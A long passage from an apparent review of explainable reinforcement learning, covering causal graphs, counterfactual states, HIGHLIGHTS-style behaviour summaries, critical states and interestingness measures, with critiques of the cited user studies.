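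The researchers filter the variables in this way to remove causally irrelevant ones, but a variable can be irrelevant to the game and still affect the agent's decisions. If a tree trained on the lamp-using lander correctly picked out the lamp, the filter would delete the lamp because it has no effect on the landing. An engineer would benefit from seeing the deleted variables, since an agent that relies on an irrelevant variable probably has a fault.

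With the combined explanations, people did better in the collaboration scenario. They also predicted the agent correctly 60% of the time in the battle scenario and 80% in the rescue scenario, both significantly more often than without explanations. The explanations therefore helped people anticipate the agent in ordinary play, but an explanation based on a correlated cue could do the same.

### Learning the graph

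In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing learn the graph from the agent's experience instead of drawing it by hand. Their program compares each state and action with the state that follows. It draws an arrow from a current variable to a later one if the two are still statistically related when all the other current variables are held constant.

The program then learns how strongly each arrow matters under each action. If x_i is the learned score of variable i for the current action, its *influence weight* is

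α_i = exp(x_i) / (1 + Σ_k exp(x_k)),

and the action itself gets the remaining weight. Say the agent trains a marine, and the number of marines on the next step could depend on the number of barracks, with a score of 1.5, and on the game time, with a score of −1. The weights are then 0.77 for barracks, 0.06 for time and 0.17 for the action. With a threshold of 0.1, the explanation would keep the arrow from barracks and drop the one from time. These weights describe how the game responds to an action. They don't show how much the agent considered the barracks when it chose that action.

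To build a causal chain, the program uses the learned model to simulate several steps, with the agent's policy choosing every action after the first. It then highlights every path from the current state to a reward. In a StarCraft task where the agent had to train as many marines as possible, one chain showed that the agent built supply depots because they let it build barracks and support more marines. In an artificial task with known causes, the method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 90% for influence weights without a learned graph.

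The learned graphs also had gaps. The StarCraft graph had no arrow from the number of workers to money, although workers collect the money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent building too few workers for the connection to show up in the data. The graph for a lander had no arrow into the variable for coming to rest. They say that the data gave too little opportunity to discover its causes, but also that the missing arrow shows that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the policy. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a lander comes to rest at most once per flight, so the causes would be hard to detect even if the whole policy were aimed at a gentle landing.

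Yu and colleagues have a better argument for faithfulness, because the same model can help train the agent. In the marine task, the agent practised partly on steps the causal model simulated, so the model shaped the policy. This connects the model to the policy more closely than fitting a graph afterwards can. However, the policy is still a separate network that receives the whole state, and it could learn to use a warning lamp from simulated flights as easily as from real ones.

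### CausalXRL

Zhang and colleagues designed CausalXRL for games in which an agent controls many units at once. Experts choose a short list of meaningful variables, such as the number of barracks on each side. For every pair of variables, the program estimates how a change in one affects the other while the rest stay the same. It adds an arrow to a graph if the middle 95% of its estimates are all positive or all negative. A *global* graph summarises many games, and a *local* one shows the strength of each arrow in a particular state.

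The researchers tested how well the local models predicted the agent's actions, using only states where the model had an arrow leading to the action. They compared the local models with a linear model and a decision tree, both of which could use any variable in the state.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
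| PongDuel (two-player Pong) | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite (a simple strategy game) | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL predicted best in every task except CartPole, the simplest, but the prediction test has the weakness described above. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as stand-ins for the policy's behaviour in the recorded games, and do not claim to recover the agent's internal reasoning.

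They also showed the graphs to eight experienced players of strategy games. With local graphs, the players answered all eight prediction questions correctly. They answered four of eight correctly when they could instead look back at earlier states and see how much each feature had contributed to the agent's output. Eight answers per condition are too few to establish much, and the researchers call the study exploratory. One of the two published questions asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. This question is close to asking what the graph shows, and players in the other condition had no graph.

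One player was puzzled by a loop in which heavy and ranged units each reduced the number of the other, until the experimenter explained that it represented a choice between the two. The loop's arrows were among the least certain, and they disappeared from the global graph when the researchers required 99% of the estimates, instead of 95%, to have the same sign.

All three methods leave important decisions to people:

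| Method | Learned from data | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|
| Distal explanations | A copy of the policy and a forecast of the later action | The variables and the whole causal graph |
| Causal world model | The arrows, equations and influence weights | The variables, the reward parts and the thresholds |
| CausalXRL | The arrows and their strengths | The variables and the threshold |

In the marine task, for instance, Yu and colleagues reduced hundreds of variables to six. The lamp can't appear in any explanation if nobody includes it among the variables. But including it isn't enough, because the recorded flights never show the lamp in different states at the same speed. To find out whether the lander uses the lamp, somebody has to switch it on or off and see what the lander does.

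### Changing the state and watching the agent

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) randomly disturb an agent's actions and learn a simple causal model of how the disturbances affect its total reward. The model can show why a table-tennis robot succeeds or fails, but not why it chose a particular stroke. To explain that choice, the experimenter has to change the state while keeping the policy fixed.

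Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used this kind of test to check claims that researchers had based on saliency maps. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further evidence. Many of the rest were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

They then tested three stories of their own, using versions of Atari games in which they could change the game itself and not just the picture:

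| Game | Story suggested by the saliency map | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | The agent aims the ball at a tunnel through the bricks | Move the tunnel sideways | The highlighting did not reliably follow the tunnel |
| Amidar | The agent uses the displayed score to find its way | Fix, reset, randomise or count down the score | The agent's reward changed, but the highlighting hardly did |
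| Amidar | The agent watches enemies that are close | Move enemies nearer or further away | The highlighting hardly changed |

The Breakout result is stronger evidence against the saliency map than against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues measured whether the highlighting moved, not whether the agent's aim changed, so the agent may still have aimed at some tunnels.

The score in Amidar is a real counterpart of the warning lamp. Changing the number on the screen doesn't affect the maze, the enemies or the points on offer, yet every change altered the total the agent earned, usually because it died early, so its policy evidently depended on the number. Lu and colleagues left the scoreboard out of their Gopher explanations because a score can't cause a reward. That is true of the game, but the Amidar agent shows that a policy may use the scoreboard anyway.

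### Pictures of what would change the agent's mind

Atrey and colleagues had to think of each change themselves. The method in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) generates the changes automatically. A *counterfactual state* is the current state with the smallest change that makes the agent choose a different action. In Space Invaders, where a ship shoots at rows of descending aliens, one agent moved left and fired. In the counterfactual state, one alien was missing and the agent moved right.

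The method starts from z₀, a compressed version of the agent's internal representation of the screen, and searches for a nearby point z that favours the other action a′. It minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′)),

where π(z, a′) is the probability of action a′ at that point. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the other action becomes more likely. A separate network then draws the screen that corresponds to the new point. People who rated such images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real) gave them 4.0 on average, compared with 5.0 for real screens.

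The researchers tested the explanations with two agents that had nearly equal scores, one of which could not see its own ship. They had tried other faults first, but an agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding. People could spot these faults by watching. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned where they were.

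After watching a video of each agent, 17 of 30 people (57%) identified the faulty one, and none could name the fault. After seeing counterfactual states, 27 (90%) identified it and 60% named the fault. The ship never moved in the faulty agent's counterfactual states, which revealed the fault. This is stronger evidence than a prediction score because people found a difference in what the policies used even though the two agents were hard to tell apart by their behaviour.

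The researchers used a stronger setting of the image generator for the faulty agent, to make the changes visible, so some of the contrast between the agents may come from the generator. The agents also choose their actions from four successive frames, but the generator draws only one. The procedure doesn't feed that picture back to check whether the agent would take the other action.

### An exact search

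When a state consists of a few separate variables, a program can simply try the alternatives. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, define the distance between two states as

d(s, s′) = Σ |x_j − x′_j| + (number of categories that differ),

where the sum runs over numerical variables such as position. Starting from the current state, their program moves outwards one unit at a time and asks the policy for its action in every state it reaches. The connected set of states with the same action is the *robustness region*. The nearest states with a different action are the *minimal counterfactuals*. Because the program queries the policy itself and not a copy, its answers about the action in each state are exact.

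In a simulated taxi task with 500 states, a fully trained agent chose to pick up its passenger when the two were in the same place. The robustness region contained only three states, which differed in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action, so the agent's choice depended on being in the same place as the passenger, as it should. When the same agent was driving south towards a passenger, the region contained 125 states, so it would have driven south for many combinations of passenger location and destination.

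The size of a region doesn't show by itself whether a decision is sound. A half-trained taxi that drove the wrong way had a region of one state, and an untrained one that drove into a wall had a region of nine. The engineer needs to know whether the action ought to depend on the variables that change it. When an agent had to cross an empty room, one of its decisions to move forward had a region of only two states, although nothing in the room seemed to require such precision. Elashkin and Grumberg take this as a sign of a brittle policy.

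The program scales with the size of the region, so large tasks need a version that stops at the nearest counterfactuals. A person also has to divide the state into variables. This division determines which states count as close, so a different one can produce different counterfactuals for the same policy.

### Impossible and unreachable states

A counterfactual state can be unrealistic in several ways. It may be *impossible* under the rules of the task. One of the pictures Olson and colleagues generated for the game Seaquest contains two submarines, although the player only ever has one. It may also be possible but *unreachable* from the current state. A taxi can start with a full tank or an empty one, but if there is no fuel station, no sequence of actions leads from empty to full. Finally, a state may be reachable in principle but never reached under the agent's policy.

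Training gives an agent no reason to behave sensibly in impossible states. A neural network will produce an action for a screen with two submarines, but that action may reveal little about how it plays when there is only one. Ordinary saliency maps have the same problem because they are made using blurred or partly covered screens, which, as Atrey and colleagues point out, the game could never produce.

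The taxi that picked up its passenger may be a milder case. The task has four destinations, but the robustness region contained only three. The missing one is presumably where the passenger was already standing. Normal trips never start with the passenger already at the destination, so the agent's different action for that destination probably doesn't reflect anything it learned about pickups.

An engineer looking for hidden dependencies should still test states outside the training data if they could occur in use. The simulator never produces a fast fall with the lamp off, but a broken bulb could produce one in a real craft, and this state distinguishes the two landers. Someone who wants to know what could have led to a different decision, however, needs a state that the agent could actually have reached.

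*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares two kinds of search for counterfactual states in EARL, a software library with four search methods. GANterfactual-RL learns from recorded states to generate new ones. The three versions of RACCER look for states that the simulator can reach. They favour states that are few actions away and lie on a path that the agent would probably take and that leads there reliably despite chance events. RACCER-HTS searches a tree of future actions, RACCER-Advance searches future actions with an evolutionary algorithm, and RACCER-Rewind changes past actions to find what would have had to go differently.

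The researchers tested the methods on an agent that moves bicycles between five hire stations. They chose 100 states in which the decision mattered a lot. They counted a state as plausible if it met three rules, one of which was that no station holds more bicycles than it has room for.

| Method | Plausible states | Features changed | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | Under a millisecond |
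| RACCER-HTS | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

GANterfactual-RL also needed more than 13 hours of training beforehand, and nearly a fifth of the states it generated broke the rules. RACCER avoids invalid states because it gets its states from the simulator, but as Saulières notes, it needs access to the way the environment works. An engineer could meet that requirement more easily for a simulated hire scheme than for a real one.

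A less obvious drawback of reachable states is that they can differ from the original state in many features at once. The bicycle agent observes 38 features, and even RACCER-HTS changed about 12 of them on average, while RACCER-Rewind changed about 23. A single action can alter stocks and shortages, and the time and weather change too. A user who compares the two states can't tell which differences changed the agent's decision. STACHE can isolate the cause by changing one variable at a time, but the state it finds may never occur. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users, so it is unknown whether people can learn anything useful from a realistic state with a dozen differences.

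## Interestingness: which moments show what an agent can do

Reward bars, causal chains and counterfactual states mostly explain decisions that somebody has already picked out. But a lander makes hundreds of decisions in one flight, and most of them are routine. Finding the informative ones by watching whole flights takes a long time, and a viewer can easily miss them.

A behaviour summary reduces what a person has to watch to a few clips. To choose them automatically, a program needs a measure of *interestingness*, the property that makes a moment worth a person's attention. The best-known measures use the agent's Q-values.

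### The gap between the best and the worst action

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

with both taken over the available actions. A state is important if the wrong action there would cost the agent a lot of future reward. A driver who misses a turn in a city can often take the next one, but missing a motorway exit may mean a long detour. For the low, fast lander, suppose the values are 62 for firing the main engine, 55 for coasting, and 50 and 47 for the two side engines. The importance is 15. High above the pad, where the lander can correct almost any mistake later, the values might be 70, 70, 69 and 68, for an importance of 2.

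The HIGHLIGHTS program runs the trained agent and builds the summary as it goes:

1. At each step, it calculates the importance of the current state.
2. It adds the state if the summary has a free place, or if the state is more important than the least important one in the summary, which it then drops.
3. It saves the steps before and after the state as a clip, because a single frame means little to a viewer.
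4. It waits a set number of steps before considering another state, so that the clips don't overlap.

In tests on Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers ran 50 games per agent and kept five 40-step clips, each ending ten steps after its important state.

The most important states may all be alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV adds diversity. Suppose a summary has room for three clips and contains two narrow escapes from ghosts, with importances of 90 and 85, and a clip of Pac-Man eating a power pellet, with an importance of 40. Then a third escape occurs, with an importance of 80. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the pellet clip with it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new state's importance only with that of the most similar state in the summary, say the escape with 85. Since 80 is lower, it leaves the new escape out and keeps the pellet clip. The designer has to supply the measure of similarity.

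### Choosing a Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. They showed 40 people summaries of two agents at a time, asked which agent should play on their behalf, and paid a 10-cent bonus for choosing the better one. The clips in the summaries came from HIGHLIGHTS, from random moments, or from the beginning of play.

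With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high as with clips from the beginning and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, those trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Clips from the beginning were especially misleading for the easiest pair, the weakest and strongest agents, apparently because the strongest agent took more risks early on.

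A second experiment with 48 people added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. For the hardest pair, agents trained for 200 and 400 games, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. There was no significant difference for the other two pairs. People explaining their choices for the hardest pair often mentioned a clip in the weaker agent's summary in which a ghost ate Pac-Man, so the more varied summary seems to have helped partly by including a failure.

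People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the first experiment, they judged the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary may think it is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, had a more practical aim. They wanted to help people decide whether to use a robot at all and, if so, when to take control from it. They call a state *critical* if the robot strongly prefers a few actions to all the others, and they give two tests for this:

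−Σ π(s, a) ln π(s, a) < t, or max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t.

The first expression is the *entropy* of the policy, which is low when the agent gives most of the probability to a few actions. The designer chooses the threshold t for each test. Ordinary training can produce a policy that is nearly deterministic in every state, and the entropy test then counts every state as critical. The researchers therefore used a training method that rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can without losing much reward, so that it is decisive only where the choice matters. In practice, they found the test based on Q-values more reliable.

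A third version of the gap appears in Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, who subtract the second-highest Q-value from the highest. The three versions can disagree, as in this invented example with four actions:

| Situation for a self-driving car | Q-values | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty road beside a cliff | 62, 61, 60, 10 | 52 | 13.75 | 1 |
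| A narrow gap in traffic | 62, 40, 40, 40 | 22 | 16.5 | 22 |

The HIGHLIGHTS rule ranks the cliff first, although three of the car's four options there are good. The other two rules rank the gap first, which is surely the more informative clip. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the HIGHLIGHTS rule may not make sense in tasks with many actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one.

Someone who sees a robot's critical states can spot three kinds of fault. The robot may take the wrong action in a critical state, treat a state as critical when it is not, as when it brakes urgently for a distant car, or fail to treat a state as critical when it is, as at a red light. Huang and colleagues first tested whether people notice these faults in the game Pong. They divided 72 people into six groups, five of which saw hand-made sets of critical states, each with at most one fault. The sixth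 was told only that the policy wins 95% of the time. Ratings of trust fell significantly when the set showed a wrong action, but not when it included a needless critical state or left out a necessary one. A missing state is hard to notice because the viewer has to think of something that isn't shown. Even in the group that saw a faultless set, almost half chose to take control in a critical state similar to one the policy had handled correctly.

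The main study used two learned policies for driving on a motorway. One crashed about once every 700 steps and the other about once every 640, but the second also failed in a few simple traffic situations. The researchers took the most critical 10% of 10,000 steps from each policy, sorted them into ten clusters, and showed some participants the most critical state from each cluster. Others saw random states or a one-minute video.

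Of the 60 participants, those who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups showed no significant difference. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The result is encouraging because the policies' crash rates were so close that a short video would rarely reveal the difference.

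The term "critical state" has since taken on other meanings. *CARL* (2025), a method for training language-model agents, identifies critical states by *high* entropy, the opposite of Huang and colleagues' test. The tests differ because Huang and colleagues wanted to show users what a robot had firmly learned, whereas CARL concentrates training on decisions where several actions still look plausible and the choice affects the outcome. For agents that use software tools, *Critical-State RL* (2026) counts a state as critical only if somebody can judge how the agent handled it within a few turns, long before the whole task ends. A report that an agent does well in critical states is therefore hard to interpret unless it defines the term.

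### Why such clips can flatter an agent

The gap between Q-values is large only if the agent expects one action to turn out much better than another. An agent that follows its Q-values then takes the better one. The resulting clips therefore tend to show the agent doing what it has learned to do at moments when it can still do well. Some important failures have small gaps, as these invented values for the lander show:

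| Situation | Fire | Coast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling fast, with time to brake | 60 | −70 | 130 |
| Falling fast, too late to brake | −95 | −96 | 1 |
| Falling fast, but the agent has not learned that this is dangerous | 57 | 58 | 1 |

A summary would include only the first situation, in which the lander brakes and lands. In the second, the agent has already made its mistake, and what it does now makes little difference. In the third, it is about to make a mistake, but its Q-values don't show this because they contain the same mistake. A program that relies on those values can't pick out a dangerous situation if the agent hasn't learned that it is dangerous.

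A summary can still include failures, because an agent may strongly prefer a bad action or something may go wrong in the steps after the important state. The clip of Pac-Man's death is an example. Amir and Amir wanted summaries to include both successes and failures, but their rule does not look for failures. They acknowledge that a weak agent may not recognise states that people would consider important, and they suggest combining the judgements of several agents.

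The rule also tends to select states in particular places. In the Pac-Man scenarios of *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the most important states were right next to food when the task was to eat it, and fairly close to a ghost when the task was to hunt it. A viewer would see Pac-Man eat food within reach but might learn little about how it finds its way to food.

This is a particular problem for comparing agents. Two agents may both have learned to eat the nearby pellet and avoid the nearby ghost, so their summaries look alike even if one is much worse in the rest of the maze. Amitai and Amir therefore select moments when two agents disagree. Their program lets one agent play and asks the other what it would do in each state. If the answers differ, the program lets the second agent play from that point for a few steps, then returns to the first. The importance of the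 disagreement is

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)|,

where s₁ and s₂ are the states the two agents end up in and V(s) adds together both agents' estimates of a state's value, after putting them on a common scale. Looking a few steps ahead avoids clips of trivial disagreements, such as whether to overtake a car on the left or the right before returning to the same lane. The agents then swap roles, because the one that plays determines which states come up. People identified the better agent significantly more often from these clips than from HIGHLIGHTS summaries. The method still can't reveal a weakness that both agents share, since they would agree on the same bad action.

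Another approach is to choose clips that would let an observer reconstruct the rest of the policy. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) concerns people who may have to stop an agent. One of its criteria is how well someone who learned from the summary could predict the agent's actions in states the summary leaves out. This criterion doesn't favour successes, but it depends on a model of how people generalise from clips. Other work shows clips beside reward bars, as in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), or summarises several agents at once. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which summarises several agents, reports that 20 people rated the new summaries slightly more complete than a baseline, but not significantly better in other respects.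 HIGHLIGHTS is still used as a baseline, for instance in the user study of *From Actions to Words* (2025).

### Rare, uncertain and difficult moments

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, set out to show an agent's limitations as well as its strengths. Their program records how often the agent visits each state, which actions it takes there and which states follow. From this record and the agent's Q-values, it extracts several *interestingness elements*:

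- *Frequent* and *infrequent* situations are states the agent has visited very often or very rarely.
- *Certain* and *uncertain* choices occur in states where the agent nearly always took the same action, or spread its choices over many.
- *Local maxima* and *minima* are states with a value at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state that has directly followed them. The value of a state is its highest Q-value.
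- *Likely sequences* are the most probable paths from a minimum to a maximum.

To measure certainty, the researchers use *evenness*, which ecologists use to describe how evenly a plot of land is divided among species:

ξ(s) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln n.

Here p(a) is the share of visits to state s on which the agent took action a, and n is the number of actions. The top line is the entropy again. Dividing by ln n, the largest possible entropy, gives a number from 0, if the agent always takes the same action, to 1, if it takes all actions equally often. For four actions with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1,

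ξ = (0.250 + 3 × 0.230) / 1.386 ≈ 0.68.

That is fairly high for an agent that clearly prefers one action. In the researchers' tests, a choice counted as certain at 0.1 or below and as uncertain at 0.85 or above. Taking one action 98% of the time and dividing the rest equally gives about 0.09, while probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 give about 0.88. The example falls between the thresholds, so it would count as neither certain nor uncertain.

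A choice can be uncertain without being difficult. A lander high above the pad may vary its actions because they are all equally good, and Huang and colleagues trained their agents to do this. The record also includes training, so an agent that tried many actions at first and later settled on one could still seem uncertain.

Maxima and minima are easier to interpret. A maximum is a situation the agent has learned to aim for, since nothing that directly follows it has a higher value, and a minimum is one it has learned to move away from. A sequence from a minimum to a maximum should show how the agent gets out of difficulty and reaches a goal.

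The formula for the likelihood of such a sequence contains an error. The accepted manuscript adds up the probabilities of the steps, but the probability that all the steps happen is their product. The difference matters if one path takes two steps with a probability of 0.9 each and another takes five steps with a probability of 0.5 each:

| Path | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps at 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.81 |
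| Five steps at 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |

Adding the step probabilities ranks the unlikely detour first, and a path that went round in circles could rank above both. The manuscript cites Dijkstra's shortest-path method, which would find the most probable path if each step had a length of −ln p, where p is the step's probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The sum may therefore be an error only in the text, not in the software, but anyone who programs the method from the text should use the product.

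Counting visits to states works only if the agent repeatedly returns to the same ones. For agents that use deep networks and rarely see exactly the same state twice, researchers need other measures, such as how evenly the network distributes probability over the actions.

### Three agents playing Frogger

Sequeira and Gervasio tested the elements on agents with known faults. In the video game Frogger, the player guides frogs across a road full of cars and then over a river on logs to reach lily pads. When two frogs reach the pads, the level is complete and the cars and logs speed up. The player has three lives and loses one by hitting a car, falling into the river, drifting off the screen on a log, or using up 100 moves on a level.

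The agents saw only what was near the frog in each of the four directions. One was well tuned. Another had badly calibrated vision and reacted to cars that were still far away. The third had an exaggerated fear of water, because it lost 10,000 points for dying in the river instead of the usual 200. Reaching a lily pad earned 5,000 points. The fearful agent also began training with lower expectations, which gave it less reason to explore. After training, each agent played 2,000 test games:

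| Agent | Average level | Deaths in the river | Deaths by car | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| Far-sighted | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fearful | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The best agent kept crossing the river, so it died there far more often than the others. The far-sighted agent was so cautious on the road that it usually ran out of moves. The fearful agent could cross the road but would not jump onto a log. It stayed between the road and the river until it ran out of moves or a car hit it.

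The researchers made 11 kinds of summary. Six contained four clips of a single element, such as four infrequent situations. Three contained two clips from each end of a scale, such as two frequent and two infrequent situations. One had a clip of each of the six elements, and the last was a single sequence from a minimum to a maximum. Each clip lasted about five seconds, and the sequence could last almost 20 seconds. The videos did not show the score, the level or the remaining lives.

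The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77, after excluding five who failed a quiz on the rules or rushed through the survey. Each participant saw six of the 11 kinds of summary, with videos of all three agents side by side. The instructions called the agents "players" so that participants would believe they were watching humans. For each player, participants said where it spent most of its time and where it needed practice. They also rated, from 1 to 5, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help to improve.

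### Right about the level, wrong about the help

The researchers compared the ratings with real performance to check how well people judged the agents relative to one another. They compared the ratings for advanced levels with the average level reached, and the ratings for help with the number of lives lost per game. They converted the three average ratings into shares that add up to 1, did the same with the real figures, and measured the divergence between the two sets of shares. A divergence of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap at all.

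| Kind of summary | Divergence for level reached | Divergence for help needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain choices | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain choices | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Certain and uncertain choices | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and infrequent situations | 0.06 | 0.06 |
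| One clip of each element | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| A single sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who watched clips of frequent situations were good at judging which agents reached high levels but poor at judging which needed help. Clips of infrequent situations had the opposite effect. A study that tested only one of these judgements would therefore have recommended the wrong clips for the other.

The situations in the clips may explain this. The well-tuned agent's frequent situations included many on the river, while the other two agents' were mostly on the road or the grass, so viewers could see which agent got furthest. But usually nothing goes wrong in an ordinary moment on the road, and viewers misjudged how much help the far-sighted and fearful agents needed. The far-sighted agent's rarest situations were on a log near the left edge of the river. Someone who saw only those would think it spent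 its time on the river and was doing well. When viewers saw both kinds of clip, the divergence was only 0.06 for each question.

The exact figures warrant some caution. Average ratings on a five-point scale are rarely so far apart that two sets of shares barely overlap, so a score of 0.92 suggests that the conversion magnified small differences. Each kind of summary also received only 36 to 50 responses, and the researchers give no margin of error for the divergences. The difference between 0.00 and 0.73 is probably real, but one between 0.06 and 0.12 may be due to chance.

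Ranking the agents correctly is also easier than judging how good each one is. For that, the researchers compared the ratings of each agent separately with its real performance, using another distance from 0 to 1. These are the distances for the level reached:

| Kind of summary | Well-tuned agent | Far-sighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Minima | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.31 | 0.73 |

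Clips of an agent's best situations gave people a fairly accurate impression of the good agent but a very inaccurate one of the mediocre agent, presumably because they made it look better than it was. Clips of the worst situations gave a more accurate impression of the mediocre agent but made people underestimate the good one. This is awkward in practice because an engineer would have to know how good the agent is before choosing the right kind of clip.

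### Why more variety did not always help

The summary with one clip of each element did badly on both questions, and people were less confident in their answers with it than with any other summary. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that such different moments confused people, and that the clips of rare situations and uncertain choices made the agents look worse than they were. The second explanation is doubtful, because the summaries that paired two opposite elements also contained many unfavourable clips and did much better. Confusion seems more likely, because viewers did not know why the program had chosen each clip and so could not tell a typical moment from a rare one. The paired summaries also had two clips of each element, so one odd clip was less likely to determine a viewer's impression. The researchers propose adding a short description of what each clip represents, which seems sensible,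 but they did not test it.

The single sequence did fairly well, with divergences of 0.12 and 0.02, and people were most confident with it. It was continuous and showed how the agent got from a bad situation to a good one, much as people would see in normal play. It could last 80 steps, about as long as four 21-step clips combined, so extra footage doesn't explain its advantage. However, its distance from the far-sighted agent's true level was 0.91, so it helped people rank the agents but didn't show them how limited the far-sighted agent was.

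### The weakness that no summary conveyed

The fearful agent's problem was that it would not jump onto logs, but according to the researchers, people thought it needed practice equally in every part of the game. The kind of summary accounted for 32% to 40% of the variation in how people rated the other two agents' level and need for help, but only 7% for the fearful one.

Sequeira and Gervasio attribute this to the agent's monotonous behaviour. It encountered 194 different situations, compared with 348 for the well-tuned agent and 390 for the far-sighted one, and it did much the same thing in most of them. Its frequent, uncertain and high-value moments therefore looked alike. The agent's weakness was also something it did not do, which a clip can show only indirectly. A viewer who sees a frog hesitate on the grass for five seconds may assume it is waiting for a log.

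Two of the study's measures exaggerate how badly people judged this agent. For the question about practice, the researchers counted only the regions where the agent died as correct, leaving out lives lost by running out of moves. The fearful agent never died in the river, so a participant who correctly answered that it needed practice there was counted as wrong. Its divergences on this question, from 0.44 to 0.80, therefore don't measure whether people noticed the problem.

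The distances for its level and need for help are also uninformative. They were 0.98 or 0.99 for every kind of summary, which would normally indicate almost complete failure. However, the measure compares the spread of the real results and people's ratings as well as their averages. This agent reached level 1 and lost all three lives in every game, so its real results did not vary, while people's ratings did. The distance would therefore be close to 1 even if the average rating were exactly right.

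Another element, which the researchers left out of the user study, did detect the problem. It compares the agent's local maxima with a list of goals supplied by the designer. The other two agents had no unexpected goals, but all three of the fearful agent's maxima were unexpected because none was in front of a lily pad. The situation it valued most was standing at the edge of the river, with water ahead and a car behind.

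## Competence: finding where an agent is strong, unsure or at risk

An agent's *competence* is what it can and cannot do in a task, and under which conditions. An average score leaves out the conditions. For example, the fearful Frogger agent never got past the first level, which showed that it played badly but not that its trouble began at the edge of the river.

Suppose two landers each crash on one flight in five. The first crashes whenever the random push at the start is strongly to the left, while the second crashes on all kinds of flights. An engineer could keep the first out of such conditions or give it more practice in them, but neither remedy would help the second. The Frogger agents that Amitai and Amir trained for their work on disagreements are a real but less clear-cut example. One agent had half the usual training and averaged 50,000 points. Another had full training but was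 worse at seeing approaching cars, and averaged 55,000. These averages cover only ten games, so the agents look about equally good, but they presumably need different fixes.

### Five measures for deep agents

*Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) replaced the earlier counts of state visits with measures calculated from an agent's neural networks at every step. The measures use only past and present information, so a program could in principle use them to alert an operator while the agent is running.

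In the table, V(s) is the agent's estimate of its future reward from state s. V̂ is that estimate rescaled so that the lowest value across all recorded episodes is 0 and the highest is 1. ξ measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions, and p₁ and p₂ are the two highest action probabilities.

| Measure | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2V̂(s_t) − 1 | The agent expects a lot of reward |
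| Confidence | 1 − 2ξ(s_t) | The agent strongly prefers a few actions |
| Goal conduciveness | sin(arctan(100 × change in V̂ per step)) | The expected reward is rising fast |
| Incongruity | [r_t + γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1})] / range of rewards | Things go better than the agent expected |
| Riskiness | 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1 | One action is far more probable than the next |

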